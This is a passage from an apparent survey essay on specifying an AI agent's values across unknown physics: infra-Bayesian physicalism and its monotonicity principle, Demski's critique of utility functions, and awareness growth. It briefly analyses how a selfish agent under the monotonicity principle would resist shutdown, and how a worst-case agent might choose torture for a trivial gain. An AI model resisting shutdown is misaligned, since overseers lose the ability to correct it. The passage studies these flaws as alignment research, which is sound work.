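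Kosoy then tried another argument, which used the idea of a testable sequence. An infinite sequence is testable if some program can read any sequence bit by bit and become certain in the long run whether it matches the infinite sequence. Kosoy stated that every testable sequence is computable, so no procedure could ever single out an uncomputable world as the true one.

That is a good reason to leave uncomputable worlds out of a theory of prediction, but a weaker reason to leave them out of a utility function that should cover every world the agent might inhabit. If the universe did contain something uncomputable, an agent without values for such worlds would base its decisions on the computable worlds that best imitated its own, much as AIXI-atomic based its decisions on a giant computer made of atoms. It might still do well if the imitations were close enough. The commenter accepted that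 Kosoy could be right, but wanted much stronger arguments before anyone built a powerful AI system with an assumption that the system might be unable to revise.

### Whether any agent could hold such values

In 2025 a researcher in algorithmic information theory, the field that studies the Solomonoff measure, questioned the whole approach. The researcher argued that agents think about many computable worlds in order to succeed in the one real world, and that people who believe in a mathematical multiverse mistake a thinking tool for part of reality. Even if the multiverse existed, the researcher doubted that any agent with limited computing power could reason about it or form preferences over it, and thought an agent that did would probably lose to rivals that cared only about their own universe.

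Dai answered that nobody can rule out that the multiverse exists or that people ought to care about all of it, so both possibilities deserve some weight. People have to work out what caring about it would involve before they can justify ignoring it. Dai also argued that the whole collection is simpler than any one world in it, because a very short program can run every program, while a program for one universe has to specify that universe's laws.

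The researcher found this circular, since running every program is simple only if one already measures simplicity by what is easy for a universal machine. An observer also has to specify where in the collection they are, which uses up the bits that the short program saved. The researcher thought there was about a 33% chance that the universe is something like a program that runs all programs, or part of a mathematical multiverse, but expected a superintelligence to conclude that the idea is mistaken. Dai asked how it could, since the idea is neither inconsistent nor contrived and no observation seems able to count against it. The researcher strongly suspected that it could but had no decisive argument, and by the end had moved slightly towards Dai's view.

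Much of this dispute concerns whether other worlds exist and matter. An agent that cares only about its own universe may still need values that apply to many kinds of world, because it doesn't know which kind it lives in. The argument about rivals does not affect such an agent, since all its effort goes into its own world.

The doubt about computing power is harder to answer. Kosoy's utility function for gliders takes only a few lines to write, but no computer can calculate its average over all programs. With the approximation in *The Role of Physics in UDT*, an agent that has found a good theory spends nearly all its effort on the histories the theory allows, as a physicist would. The agent still has to find what it values in those histories. It is much easier to imagine a short program that finds gliders in a computer's memory than one that finds human happiness in quantum fields.

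## Values defined over which computations run

A program can find gliders in a computer's memory because a glider is a pattern in a computation, and the circuits matter only because they carry out that computation. Perhaps everything of value is also a pattern in a computation. If so, designers could define an agent's utility function over the computations a world runs and their results, without referring to quarks, strings or circuits.

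Kosoy and Appel build a decision theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism on this idea. They argue that physical states cannot be the domain of the utility function, because each theory of physics has its own set of states. They consider a translation from each theory into a fixed vocabulary of diamonds or paperclips, much like de Blanc's, to be just another bridge rule. As in Kosoy's example of the towel over the camera, such a translation makes contrived laws simple to specify, such as one that doubles a constant of nature whenever all the paperclips are red.

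### Why physics alone predicts no observations

A theory of quantum fields has no terms for cameras or images and does not specify which lump of matter is the agent. It therefore predicts no observations without a bridge rule, which says how to read the agent's observations out of the physics and is probably longer than the theory itself. Kosoy and Appel conclude that an agent that favours short hypotheses about its observations does not really favour simple physics. Before it has any data, it considers itself about as likely to be a random clump of dust in space as a robot, because the bridge rules for the two are about equally long. It also cannot count the theory of evolution as an explanation of its own existence, because all its hypotheses assume that it exists.

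Kosoy and Appel argue that even if a learner like AIXI needs only about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes to learn a thousand-bit rule, other learners may make far more mistakes per bit. For instance, an agent that has to find a binary password by trial and error faces twice as many possibilities with each extra digit.

In their alternative, the agent considers each theory from the outside and searches the world it describes for the agent's own program. To do this, the agent needs a way to tell which programs a world runs.

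### A joint belief about physics and programs

A hypothesis in this framework is a pair (Φ, Θ). Φ is a set of physical states or histories, and it can differ between hypotheses. Θ is a joint belief about which physical state is actual and what various programs output.

Γ is the set of possible ways to assign an output to every program under consideration. For two programs that each output 0 or 1, Γ has four members. Only one of these is mathematically correct, but an agent with limited computing power may not know which. Each member also assigns outputs to programs that never stop, which is harmless because no observation could contradict them.

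Θ can link the two subjects. For example, when a computer is about to display the result of a long calculation, the agent may be confident that the number on the screen will match the correct result without knowing either one.

An infra-Bayesian agent represents its beliefs as a set of probability distributions, instead of the single distribution a Bayesian agent uses. It treats none of them as more likely than the others and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected utility across the set. Kosoy gave Filan the example of a sequence in which the even-numbered bits follow a simple pattern and the odd-numbered bits follow a rule that the agent has not thought of. A Bayesian agent may fail to learn even the simple pattern, because none of its complete hypotheses fits the odd bits. An infra-Bayesian agent can have a hypothesis about the even bits that leaves the odd ones open. An agent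 inside the universe needs such partial hypotheses because it cannot hold a complete description of something larger than itself.

### Which computations a world runs

Kosoy tests whether a world runs a program by supposing first that the program outputs 0, then that it outputs 1, and comparing what the physical world would be like in each case. If it would be the same in both, there is no reason to think the world runs the program. If the two cases have no physical state in common, the world certainly runs it.

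In an intermediate case, a lamp is on with 90% probability if the output is 1 and with 30% probability if the output is 0. The two distributions overlap by 30% for "on" and 10% for "off", or 40% in total. The program therefore runs with at least 60% probability.

The formal version of the test, the bridge transform, adds a set α to each combination of outputs *y* and physical state *x*. This set contains every assignment of outputs compatible with the physical facts. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates α with the calculation 7 × 9. If every member of α gives the answer 63, the world runs the calculation. If some members give 16 and others 42, nothing physical in that world can depend on the answer, so nobody there has ever, for example, typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

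The transform takes the agent's belief Θ and produces a set of distributions over triples (*y*, α, *x*). A distribution belongs to the set if it meets two conditions:

- *y* is always a member of α.
- Replacing outputs with others that α allows never contradicts Θ. More exactly, take any rule that replaces each *y* with some member of Γ, apply it throughout, discard the cases where the new *y* is outside α, and ignore α. The result must be one of the distributions in Θ. (Their probabilities may add up to less than 1, so discarding cases is allowed.)

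The agent can use the same test to locate itself. To work out whether a theory predicts that it will see a red room, it considers its own program with a red room as input and supposes first that the program raises the left hand, then that it raises the right. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the theory implies that the agent sees a red room. This test needs no bridge rule, so the true theory is not penalized for including one. Kosoy and Appel conclude that distant simulators could still try to mislead such an agent, but that their hypotheses would no longer be overwhelmingly more probable than the truth.

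The test does not count copies. Kosoy doubts that the number of copies is well defined, because a single computer might have thicker wires or calculate every byte twice to guard against errors.

### Two worlds with the same value

A utility function can be defined without referring to physical laws, as in this small example. Let program *P* simulate a certain pattern in the Game of Life and output 1 if the pattern ends as two gliders, or 0 if it ends as one. The agent does not know which output *P* gives. If the world runs *P*, the agent's utility is 2 when the output is 1 and 1 when the output is 0. If the world does not run *P*, its utility is 0.

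In world A, an electronic computer runs *P* and turns on a lamp if the output is 1. In world B, which has no electricity, a system of pipes runs *P*. It leaves a tank empty if the output is 0, and either half full or full if the output is 1. World C has a lamp that stays on whatever *P* outputs.

| World | Physical states | Largest α allowed | Utility if *P* outputs 1 | Utility if *P* outputs 0 | Worst case |
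|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | lamp off, lamp on | the actual output only | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | tank empty, half full, full | the actual output only | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | lamp on | both outputs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In world A, suppose the output is 1, the lamp is on, and α contains both outputs. Changing the output to 0 gives "output 0, lamp on", which the agent's belief excludes. So α can contain only 1. The same reasoning applies to a half-full or full tank in world B. In world C, the change is consistent with the agent's belief, so α can contain both outputs.

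The utility function takes *y* and α as inputs, not *x*. An agent that discovers it lives in world B rather than world A therefore does not need to translate its utility function, even though one world has two states and the other has three.

World C also shows why the belief has to be a set of distributions. Suppose the agent gave each output a probability of 50%. Changing every output to 0 would raise the probability of 0 to 100%, which contradicts that belief. The transform would then rule out any α that contains both outputs, so *P* would count as running even though nothing depends on it. According to Kosoy, nearly every program would count as running in every world if the belief were a single probability distribution.

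This makes "running" look uncomfortably subjective, because if Θ contains a mathematical fact, that fact counts as physically present in every state Θ allows. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge the problem and tentatively answer that the agent is part of the world, so once it has learned a fact, the world's physical state reflects that fact. A second agent who knows this should agree. They want a formal theory of this agreement. A value specification needs such a theory because, without it, two agents with the same utility function could disagree about which valued things exist.

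### The monotonicity principle

In world C, the definition allows an α with both outputs and also an α with only the actual output. The definition only excludes sets that are too large, so an agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't.

Kosoy's explanation is that any description of the world may turn out to be coarse. People can describe the same events in terms of tennis balls, bacteria, atoms or quantum fields, and a finer description may reveal programs that a coarser one missed. So for any program, the agent can't rule out that something smaller than quantum fields is running it.

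This greatly affects values, because the agent judges its plans by the worst case. Suppose *P* simulates a person in agony, and the agent's utility is −10 if the world runs *P* and 0 otherwise. World A is worth −10. In the worst case, something unseen runs *P* in world C, so world C is also worth −10 and the agent has no reason to prefer it. Kosoy and Appel prove that any utility function gives the same results as one that never falls when more computations run. They therefore require utility functions to have this property, which they call the monotonicity principle.

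Kosoy draws out some odd consequences:

- The destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome.
- Creating an additional, causally separate world can never make things worse overall, whatever happens in it.
- For an agent that values only its own observations, death is the worst outcome, and extra copies of the agent are never bad.

Suppose such an agent can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green one. It may prefer red to green, but having both experiences must be at least as good as having either alone, and having neither must be the worst case, so it cannot hate green rooms so much that it would rather see nothing. Kosoy and Appel point out that this also makes it harder to get a selfish agent to accept being shut down.

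People can easily imagine fates worse than death, so the principle seems to exclude human values. Kosoy and Appel list four possible responses, roughly from most to least plausible. The first is that humans may not be perfect physicalists, and the second is that the formalism may be wrong. The third is that perhaps an agent can never be sure that death is the end, so someone who prefers death to suffering is betting on what comes after. The fourth is to accept the consequences. The third response seems strained, since many people who would choose death over torture expect nothing to follow it.

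Kosoy and Appel also argue that the principle might do little harm in practice. An AI system with a user's values in this form would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but if those were the only options, something would already have gone badly wrong. The system might also create several separate worlds, one good and others terrible. They think it would usually have little incentive to do this, but that a system serving several users might make a world for each, and one user's world might contain what another considers atrocities.

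*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, a critique from 2023, describes an agent that can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about whatever it has not observed, so it assumes that the insides of quarks already contain vast numbers of identical tortures. If each additional identical torture adds less badness than the last, one more hardly matters. For example, if total badness grows as the square root of the number of copies and a million already exist, another adds only 0.05% as much badness as the first. The agent assumes there are no hidden copies of the ice cream, because those would be good, so the ice cream counts in full and the agent chooses the torture.

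Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything at all to be running somewhere. The framework makes that assumption because it helps keep beliefs sensible when descriptions become more detailed. Kosoy conjectures that this matters for learning, but nobody knows whether it is necessary. Kosoy correctly identifies the cause of the problem, but this does not improve the agent's choice.

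### Attempts to remove it

A commenter on the critique suggested a different worst case, in which designers would assign zero utility to an environment thoroughly scrambled by random disturbances. The agent would then assume that unknown influences push utility towards zero from above or below, instead of always lowering it. For example, it would expect random sabotage to damage a city but improve a place built for torture. The commenter did not know how this change would affect the framework's theorems.

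*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents a more developed solution, with mathematics by Kosoy. It replaces the original transform with a "conservative" one, which starts from the most permissive sets α that the original allows. In effect, a program runs only if the agent's belief contains a reason why it must. In world C, α must then contain both outputs, so the agent can be confident that *P* is not running. If *P* simulates a person in agony, world C is worth 0 and world A is worth −10, as one would hope. The new version also gives selfish agents many other ways to value several copies of themselves, whereas Kosoy and Appel's original construction considered only the best-off copy.

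The solution has a drawback, which world C also illustrates. While the agent knows nothing about the output of *P*, it concludes that *P* is not running. If it then learns that the output is 1, it has to conclude that *P* is running, although the lamp is on exactly as before. Extra information should only eliminate possibilities, but here it introduces one that the agent had ruled out. Under the original transform, the agent considers it possible all along that *P* is running.

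Kosoy and Appel had mentioned a similar workaround in 2021, which they called easy but expected to impair learning somehow. Even after devising the new transform, Kosoy thinks the old principle reflects a real limit, namely that an agent can learn that a program is running but cannot confidently learn that it is not. The new transform makes it possible to state values much closer to human ones. How serious its drawbacks are will remain unclear until someone develops a theory of how these agents learn.

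### Diamonds, wilderness and other material things

This kind of value specification leaves out the physics that carries out a computation, but the computation itself can include a model of physics. Kosoy told Filan that a paperclip maximizer with such values needs some model of physics in which paperclips can be defined. Its goal is then for the world to run that model with many paperclips in it.

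Kosoy and Appel suggest that designers could start from classical physics and define diamond by its physical and chemical properties, or start from quantum mechanics and define it by its molecular structure. The two definitions may cover the same stones in the actual world but different things in worlds with other laws. Kosoy and Appel say that neither is the right one, and that the choice is a matter of definition. This position is consistent, but it leaves the designers to answer a large part of the original question.

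They work out an example of an agent that values gliders, a successor to Kosoy's earlier glider maximizer. The agent looks for parts of a Game of Life history that the world computes, including all the earlier cells those parts depend on. It assumes the worst about the rest of the history and takes the value of the best history it finds. If a glider at tick *t* is worth 0.9<sup>*t*</sup>, a computer that runs a single glider for the first ten ticks is worth 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or about 6.5. A second computer that runs a different game worth 5 adds nothing, because only the best history counts. Kosoy says designers could add up the values instead, but chose the best history because it seemed less extreme.

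The same recipe is supposed to work for diamonds, with a theory of physics in place of the rules of the Game of Life. A computer can follow those rules exactly, but a real stone follows the equations of classical chemistry only approximately. Kosoy and Appel propose treating the theory as incomplete, so that it leaves some of what happens open, but they do not know what to do if the theory involves chance. One reader asked what evidence there is that this approach can turn a rough model of physics into a usable utility function. Until someone fills these gaps, it is uncertain whether an ordinary diamond in a ring would count as running the computation that defines diamond.

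Wilderness is a harder test for this framework. Much of what people value in a forest could be part of a computation, including how its plants and animals live together and the fact that nobody has ever logged it. But someone who values it partly because it consists of living wood and soil would reject a perfect simulation as a substitute, and the framework cannot express that preference. Filan asked whether an agent could want chairs if the world is classical and sofas if it is quantum. Kosoy answered that in some sense it could not, because the framework treats a thing and a simulation of it as equally valuable.

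Kosoy accepts that some people will object to this, but thinks others may find it liberating. Learning that the world is made of strings instead of quarks would be a strange reason to care less about trees and happy people. The argument is convincing for people, their relationships, and anything else we would still value after such a discovery. But when people value something for the matter it is made of, the framework replaces that value with a different one in a new world.

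### What the physical states are for

In Kosoy and Appel's framework, Φ affects how much weight each hypothesis gets. An agent should favour simple laws of physics, and it needs a description of the physical world to judge which laws are simple. The agent discards the physical states before it applies its utility function, so a reader asked how Φ could help to solve ontology identification. Kosoy answered that it isn't meant to. Kosoy and Appel solve that problem by asserting that the results of computations, together with the physical facts about them, are the correct ontology for values.

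Kosoy added that the theory might be reformulated without Φ. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* partly does this by defining hypotheses directly over computations and the facts about which ones run, though it still uses Φ to construct them. Kosoy's answer clears up the confusion, but it also shows how much the theory relies on the assertion that all value lies in computations. The mathematics of Φ contains no argument for that assertion.

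The original framework also described physics as a set of states, which suits a classical universe better than a quantum one. This is a limitation because a value specification for all worlds should at least cover the actual one. Kosoy later proposed a way to include quantum mechanics. Each measurable quantity has a value, with the usual quantum probabilities, but the hypothesis leaves the correlations between different quantities completely open. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) develops this approach with examples and theorems.

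*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* identifies the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. Researchers would like to prove regret bounds, which limit how much worse an agent does than one that knew the true hypothesis from the start. Kosoy told Filan that simple bounds should be provable if the agent can find out by experiment which universe it is in while losing almost no utility. Without that assumption, an experiment might do irreversible harm before the agent learns anything from it. One proposal is therefore to focus on what the agent can learn about mathematics by running programs, provided that running them has no side effects that matter. That condition is awkward here because the agent's values depend on which programs run.

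## Values defined over statements and extended as the agent learns

A utility function over physical states, execution histories or lists of computations takes as input a description of a world that is complete, at least in every respect the agent cares about. An agent that valued individual statements would not need such descriptions. Learning new physics would give it new statements to value without making its old values undefined.

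### Three premises about utility

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, calls the view he opposes "reductive utility". It has three premises:

1. The possible worlds are physical configurations of the universe. There is some basic stuff, such as quarks or strings, and the facts about it determine everything else.
2. Utility is a function that gives each of these worlds a number.
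3. The function is computable. Given a world written as an infinite string of bits, some program can calculate its utility to within any margin of error.

The first premise requires an agent to start from the world's basic constituents, which it does not know. Demski starts from the agent, whose beliefs can concern anything it can think about. Tables have the same standing as quarks because the agent infers both from experience. Demski also doubts that a description of a world is ever complete, since one can always add another fact, perhaps in terms that nobody has thought of yet. An agent may believe that its description is complete, but that belief is itself another statement about the world.

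The second premise allows an agent to value things it never observes, but the utility function must define those things in terms of the basic physical stuff. If the agent values beauty, the function must contain a beauty detector that works on quarks. The premise also implies that an agent who knew all the physical facts could not still be uncertain about value.

The usual argument for the third premise is that an agent has to use its utility function in calculations. Wentworth replied in a comment on Demski's post that people constantly pursue goals they cannot evaluate. A general cannot calculate the probability of victory from everything the army knows, but can still tell that some actions make victory more likely.

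Demski later acknowledged that the premises are separable and that the post offers an alternative to one particular view but does not refute utility functions in general. The correction is fair because someone could reject the first premise and keep the other two.

### The button that nobody may ever press

Demski's example against the third premise is a version of the procrastination paradox. An agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. Waiting another day doesn't reduce the utility of pressing it. Suppose a world is a string with one digit per day, which is 1 if the agent presses the button that day and 0 otherwise. A program could read the digits until it found a 1 and then print 10. If the agent never presses the button, the program runs forever without printing −10.

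No program can solve this problem. Suppose one could calculate the utility of every world to within 1 unit. Given the string of endless zeros, it would print a number close to −10 after reading finitely many digits, say the first thousand. It would then print the same number for a world with a thousand zeros followed by a 1, whose utility is 10. The third premise therefore excludes a goal that anyone can understand. The goal that life should never die out has a similar form, because no finite stretch of history can show that it has been achieved.

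A defender of reductive utility could welcome this result, because excluding the goal also avoids the paradox. But Demski wants a theory that can represent such goals in case people have them.

### The Jeffrey-Bolker framework

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a decision theory in the 1960s that needs no complete worlds. It starts with a collection of statements that the agent can combine using "and", "or" and "not". Each statement has a probability P and, unless it is a contradiction, a value V, which is roughly how good it would be to learn that the statement is true. The agent's options are statements too, such as "I build the mine". For any two incompatible statements A and B with positive probability, the values must obey an averaging rule:

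V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose a closed box contains a diamond with probability 0.3, a piece of glass with probability 0.1, and otherwise nothing. If the diamond is worth 20 and the glass 0, the statement "there is a stone in the box" is worth (0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.4 = 15. When values are defined over statements, none of these three values is more basic than the others. An agent that started with 15 for a stone and 0 for glass would have to value the diamond at 20. On the reductive view, the agent would instead derive all three values from the utilities of complete worlds.

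Bolker proved that if an agent's preferences among statements meet certain conditions, some probability function P and value function V represent them. London and Mohseni (2025) explain in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that the framework uses a collection in which every statement, however detailed, divides into more detailed ones. So no statement in the collection describes a complete world.

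The agent with the button can now calculate what its future is worth without examining an infinite string. If *p* is its probability of never pressing the button, its future is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 10 − 20*p*. Suppose *p* starts at 0.2, and the agent gives the first day a 40% chance of being the day it presses, the second 20%, the third 10% and so on. Its future is worth 6 at the start, 3.3 after one day without a press, 0 after two and −7.8 after five. Pressing immediately is worth 10, more than any of these values, so the agent presses.

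One commenter argued that utility functions could do this equally well, because a function is trivial to compute if the only possibilities are "the button gets pressed" and "it never does". Demski replied that two possibilities would not be enough, because the agent observes individual days and might also care how good each one is. The commenter also seems to concede Demski's main point, since "the button gets pressed" is a statement that covers infinitely many worlds.

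Another commenter thought the framework poorly matched how people judge actions, which is by considering how likely various outcomes are and how good each would be. Demski answered that complete outcomes are too detailed to imagine, so people work with simplified ones and try to keep them consistent. The commenter replied that people can understand a function, such as x², without imagining each of its inputs. This is true of functions with a short formula, but nobody has such a formula for human values.

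### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy agrees that an agent's values should not depend on microscopic physics but, in a review of Demski's post, calls the Jeffrey-Bolker framework at best a hint of a solution. A complete theory would have to specify the language in which the agent forms statements and how observations change the values it assigns to them. It would also need theorems showing that the agent behaves well.

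Kosoy also thinks the framework is unnecessary, because designers could define utility in macroscopic terms, such as people, and let the agent learn a finer model of how macroscopic things behave. Infra-Bayesian physicalism keeps a utility function and still addresses the problem of ontology, though Kosoy admits the monotonicity principle is a serious caveat.

Kosoy is not convinced that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and would rather understand the computable ones first. A goal like the button one can also leave an agent with no best policy. Suppose pressing on day *n* is worth 10 − 1/*n*, and never pressing is worth −10. Pressing a day later is always better, but waiting forever is the worst option. Demski would accept a policy whose losses stay within some limit, but admits that such limits are harder to establish for utility than for beliefs.

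Kosoy's strongest objection is that values of statements can be uncomputable too. For example, coin tosses could select a random program at the beginning of time, and the button could be pressed on day *n* if and only if the program stops after *n* steps. The probability of a press on any given day is computable. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program ever stops, which is called Chaitin's constant. No algorithm can compute this number to arbitrary precision, so the value 10 − 20*p* is also uncomputable.

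Demski notes in the discussion that the framework does not require the probability of "some day" to equal the sum over all the days, so the agent might be able to use any number its calculations had not yet excluded. The agent would remain coherent, but its estimate could be badly wrong.

Demski's preferred theory is based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements, including mathematical ones, before anyone can prove or refute them. The agent may revise its expectations in any way that does not make it too easy to exploit with a "Dutch book", a set of bets on which it loses money whatever happens. Demski admits that if delay brought real benefits, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while always expecting to press it later. Its designers would probably object to this behavior, but the agent's beliefs could still be coherent at every stage.

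Demski and Kosoy also disagree about whether values can ever be complete. Demski imagines reconciling an economist's picture, in which only individuals have utility, with a hippie's picture of good energy and people on the same wavelength. Demski suggests that this philosophical work might never end, so there might never be a fixed set of things for a utility function to apply to. Kosoy sees no reason for a mathematical theory of rational agents to reconcile such pictures. In Kosoy's view, people's preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, and an AI system should learn how they change.

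Kosoy's specification would be fixed but useful only in worlds where the macroscopic vocabulary applied. Demski's could grow to suit a new world, but designers could not inspect the final version beforehand.

### When a concept splits

Suppose "this stone is diamond" has the value 10. New physics then divides diamond into two kinds, one that makes up 99% of all diamond and one that makes up 1%. The averaging rule requires the new values to average to 10, but many pairs do:

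| Value of the common kind | Value of the rare kind | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 + 0.1 = 10 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 9.999 + 0.001 = 10 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 + 10 = 10 |

All three agents are coherent, and all of them valued diamond at 10 before the discovery. They behave alike as long as the two kinds of diamond come mixed in the usual proportions. Once someone invents a machine that makes only the rare kind, one agent values its output at 10, another at 0.1 and the third at 1,000.

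Letting both kinds inherit the old value is a natural default that is sometimes wrong. If the old concept had been "hard, clear stone" and the new physics separated diamond from a good imitation, the imitation would also inherit the value 10.

Giving "diamond" a value does not determine what "diamond, in a world with other laws" is worth. Suppose an agent values one kind of diamond at 10.1 and another at 0.1. If 99% of diamonds are the first kind, an unidentified diamond is worth 0.99 × 10.1 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 10. In a world where the shares are reversed, it is worth 0.01 × 10.1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.2. The framework permits this difference, whereas Leonard Savage's standard theory requires an outcome to have the same value in every state of the world. The agent can express the statement about a world with other laws, but someone still has to choose its value.

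London and Mohseni add a condition on how values change, the "refinement reflection principle". It requires an agent's current value for an option to equal the value it expects to assign that option after more careful thought. For example, the agent cannot expect that more thought will raise its value for diamond.

They use this principle to show that, under broad conditions, an agent should expect to gain by refining its values before it acts. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange, and each at first thinks that any gain for one is a loss for the other. Then they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so both can do better than if they split the orange in the ordinary way. In simplified form, the reason is that an undivided option is worth the average of its possible versions. If those versions differ in value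 and the agent can choose between them, the best one is worth more than the average.

The orange example is persuasive because the arborist wanted seeds all along. However, the principle alone does not ensure that refinement uncovers something the agent already wanted. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose its new values for the two kinds of diamond. Heads gives (10.1, 0.1) and tails gives (9.9, 19.9). Each kind's value averages 10 across the two outcomes, so the agent satisfies the principle. If it can choose which kind to make, it expects its best option to be worth (10.1 + 19.9) / 2 = 15 after the toss, compared with 10 before. London and Mohseni have careful reflection in mind, and restrict their account to commitments the agent already endorses. The mathematics does not enforce that restriction, and without it the principle permits the coin toss.

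### Choosing without a given list of states

Designers might hope to avoid writing down states and outcomes. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) starts with choices as people describe them and treats each choice as a small program. The program can be a simple act, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", or an instruction of the form "if *t* then *a* else *b*", where *t* is a test such as "the economy will be strong next year".

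Their main condition on preferences, called cancellation, concerns two lists that contain the same choices in different orders. The agent cannot consider every choice on one list at least as good as its counterpart on the other, and one of them strictly better. The theorem uses a stronger version, which compares the lists separately for each combination of test results. If the agent's preferences satisfy it, one can construct states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities that make the agent an expected-utility maximizer. (If the agent cannot compare some choices, the construction may need several probability distributions or utility functions.)

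The agent may have no words for the constructed states. Suppose an investor ranks 100 shares of Google below $50,000 and above nothing. One construction uses two states, one where the shares are as good as $50,000 and one where they are worthless. A second investor might call these states "Google is a good investment" and "Google is a bad investment", while the first has no such concepts. The two investors can still have the same preferences and trade with each other. Similarly, an agent could have definite preferences about diamonds without knowing the right physics, or any physics.

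The theory also allows an agent to treat two descriptions of the same thing differently. Blume and colleagues cite an experiment on lung cancer treatments in which 18% of people preferred radiation to surgery when they read how many patients survived, and 44% did when they read the equivalent figures for how many died. In the theory, "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are separate tests until the agent accepts an axiom that connects them.

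Concepts can merge as well as split. Suppose an agent values "gemstone" at 10 and "lattice of carbon atoms" at 4, then learns that they are the same thing. It must now give them a single value, but coherence does not determine whether that should be 10, 4 or something in between.

This theory still fixes part of the specification, because the language of tests is given in the decision problem from the start and limits which rankings are possible. Within those limits, an agent may leave some comparisons open and settle them later. Blume and colleagues represent this as uncertainty about which complete ranking is the agent's own. They leave the discovery of new tests to future work.

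### Growing awareness

Economists and philosophers call the discovery of new possibilities "awareness growth". Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for it in 2013, known as reverse Bayesianism: the relative probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives the rule as

π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

where E and F are events the agent already knew about, and π₀ and π₁ are its probabilities before and after the discovery. Suppose a jeweller thinks a stone is diamond with probability 2/3 and glass with probability 1/3, then hears of moissanite, another clear gem. If moissanite gets probability 0.1, diamond must get 0.6 and glass 0.3. The rule does not determine the 0.1, and it does not supply a value for moissanite.

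*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) notes that Karni and Vierø later extended their approach to agents that expect to discover something new. Such an agent can assign a utility to an outcome it cannot yet describe. It may be able to use this utility to decide how willing to be to explore, but it cannot use it to rank unforeseen outcomes against each other, because they all share one number.

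In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson say that an agent is aware of a possibility if it could consider it when making a decision, without more evidence or reflection. They imagine a conservationist who cares only about eradicating weeds and pests, and who is deciding whether to release a moth to eat an invasive cactus. The conservationist considers whether the moth will eat the cactus, but not whether it might eat native plants and become a pest itself. Steele and Stefánsson argue that nobody can predict which new possibilities they will discover, though people can learn to recognize situations in which such discoveries are likely.

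They accept that new awareness can radically change beliefs, and they criticize reverse Bayesianism. They propose instead that an agent's current probabilities should match those it expects to have after its awareness grows. London and Mohseni describe a companion principle for preferences, under which a rational agent should not expect its ranking of options to change.

Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's basic values as given. That works for the conservationist, because a moth that destroys native plants is clearly a pest, so the original goal already covers it. The list of possibilities grows without any change to the specification. But the diamond agent's discovery raises the question of what its goal covers.

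De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that all awareness growth is refinement, an increase in the agent's ability to tell possibilities apart, so even discoveries that seem to add something new are splits like this one. On this view, the jeweller who hears of moissanite has divided an old possibility, "something else", into moissanite and the rest. If de Canson is right, the averaging rule applies to every discovery, but it also leaves freedom in how to divide the old value each time.

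### Whether caring depends on how one divides the possibilities

The awareness literature mostly treats an agent's values as separate from its way of dividing up possibilities. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues that the two cannot be fully separated in human beings. One example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. She says and feels that the dietary laws do not matter, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself, "Meat or dairy?" Asking "Spicy or not?" might lead to a different lunch. According to Aronowitz, Masha's old values persist in the question she asks, so she is ambivalent about her former way of life.

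Designers of an agent with a single purpose, such as solving a maze, can fix its rewards first and then choose how to divide the maze by weighing the quality of the resulting plans against the computation they require. That division only reflects the rewards. In people, divisions also come from language, habit and earlier commitments. Aronowitz cites an experiment in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when a moving object changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion.

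The experiment supports the claim that people's divisions do not come only from their current goals, but it does not show that French speakers care more about changes of direction. Aronowitz's further claim, that divisions are part of what people value, rests on cases like Hamza's. Hamza always picks the option that is best for birds. When he has to buy windows, he compares single with double panes, although he knows that visible coatings matter more to birds. On the usual view, he cares about birds and has framed the decision badly. Aronowitz argues that if he does this consistently, he is ambivalent about birds, and could become coherent by changing either his explicit values or how he divides the options.

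The usual view seems more natural for Hamza, who would probably be annoyed to learn what he had overlooked. Masha's case is harder to dismiss as a mistake. If Aronowitz is right about her, an agent's values could change while the numbers in its value specification stayed fixed, because learning new physics had led it to sort the world differently.

Aronowitz limits the argument to agents with limited computing power. In Jeffrey's theory, dividing a statement more finely does not change its value, because the averaging rule keeps the parts consistent with the whole. An ideal agent would also consider every available option, including coated windows. A real agent has to choose a few questions to ask, and a specification that assigns values only to answers does not determine which questions to choose.

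### Values that have to keep up with novelty

Benson-Tilsen (2025) suggests in *Ah Motiva 2* that some values are open by nature. To value blueberries, a person must be able to refer to them, and that reference is to whatever blueberries really are, including what nobody has yet discovered about them. A value tied to the concepts of one moment would leave out anything discovered later.

Benson-Tilsen's clearest example is the wish to have a parliamentary government. This wish requires a certain process of debate and voting to settle budgets, laws and questions that nobody can now foresee, but it does not favour a particular budget or law. Someone could rank worlds afterwards from the parliament's decisions, but ranking them in advance might require simulating all the debates.

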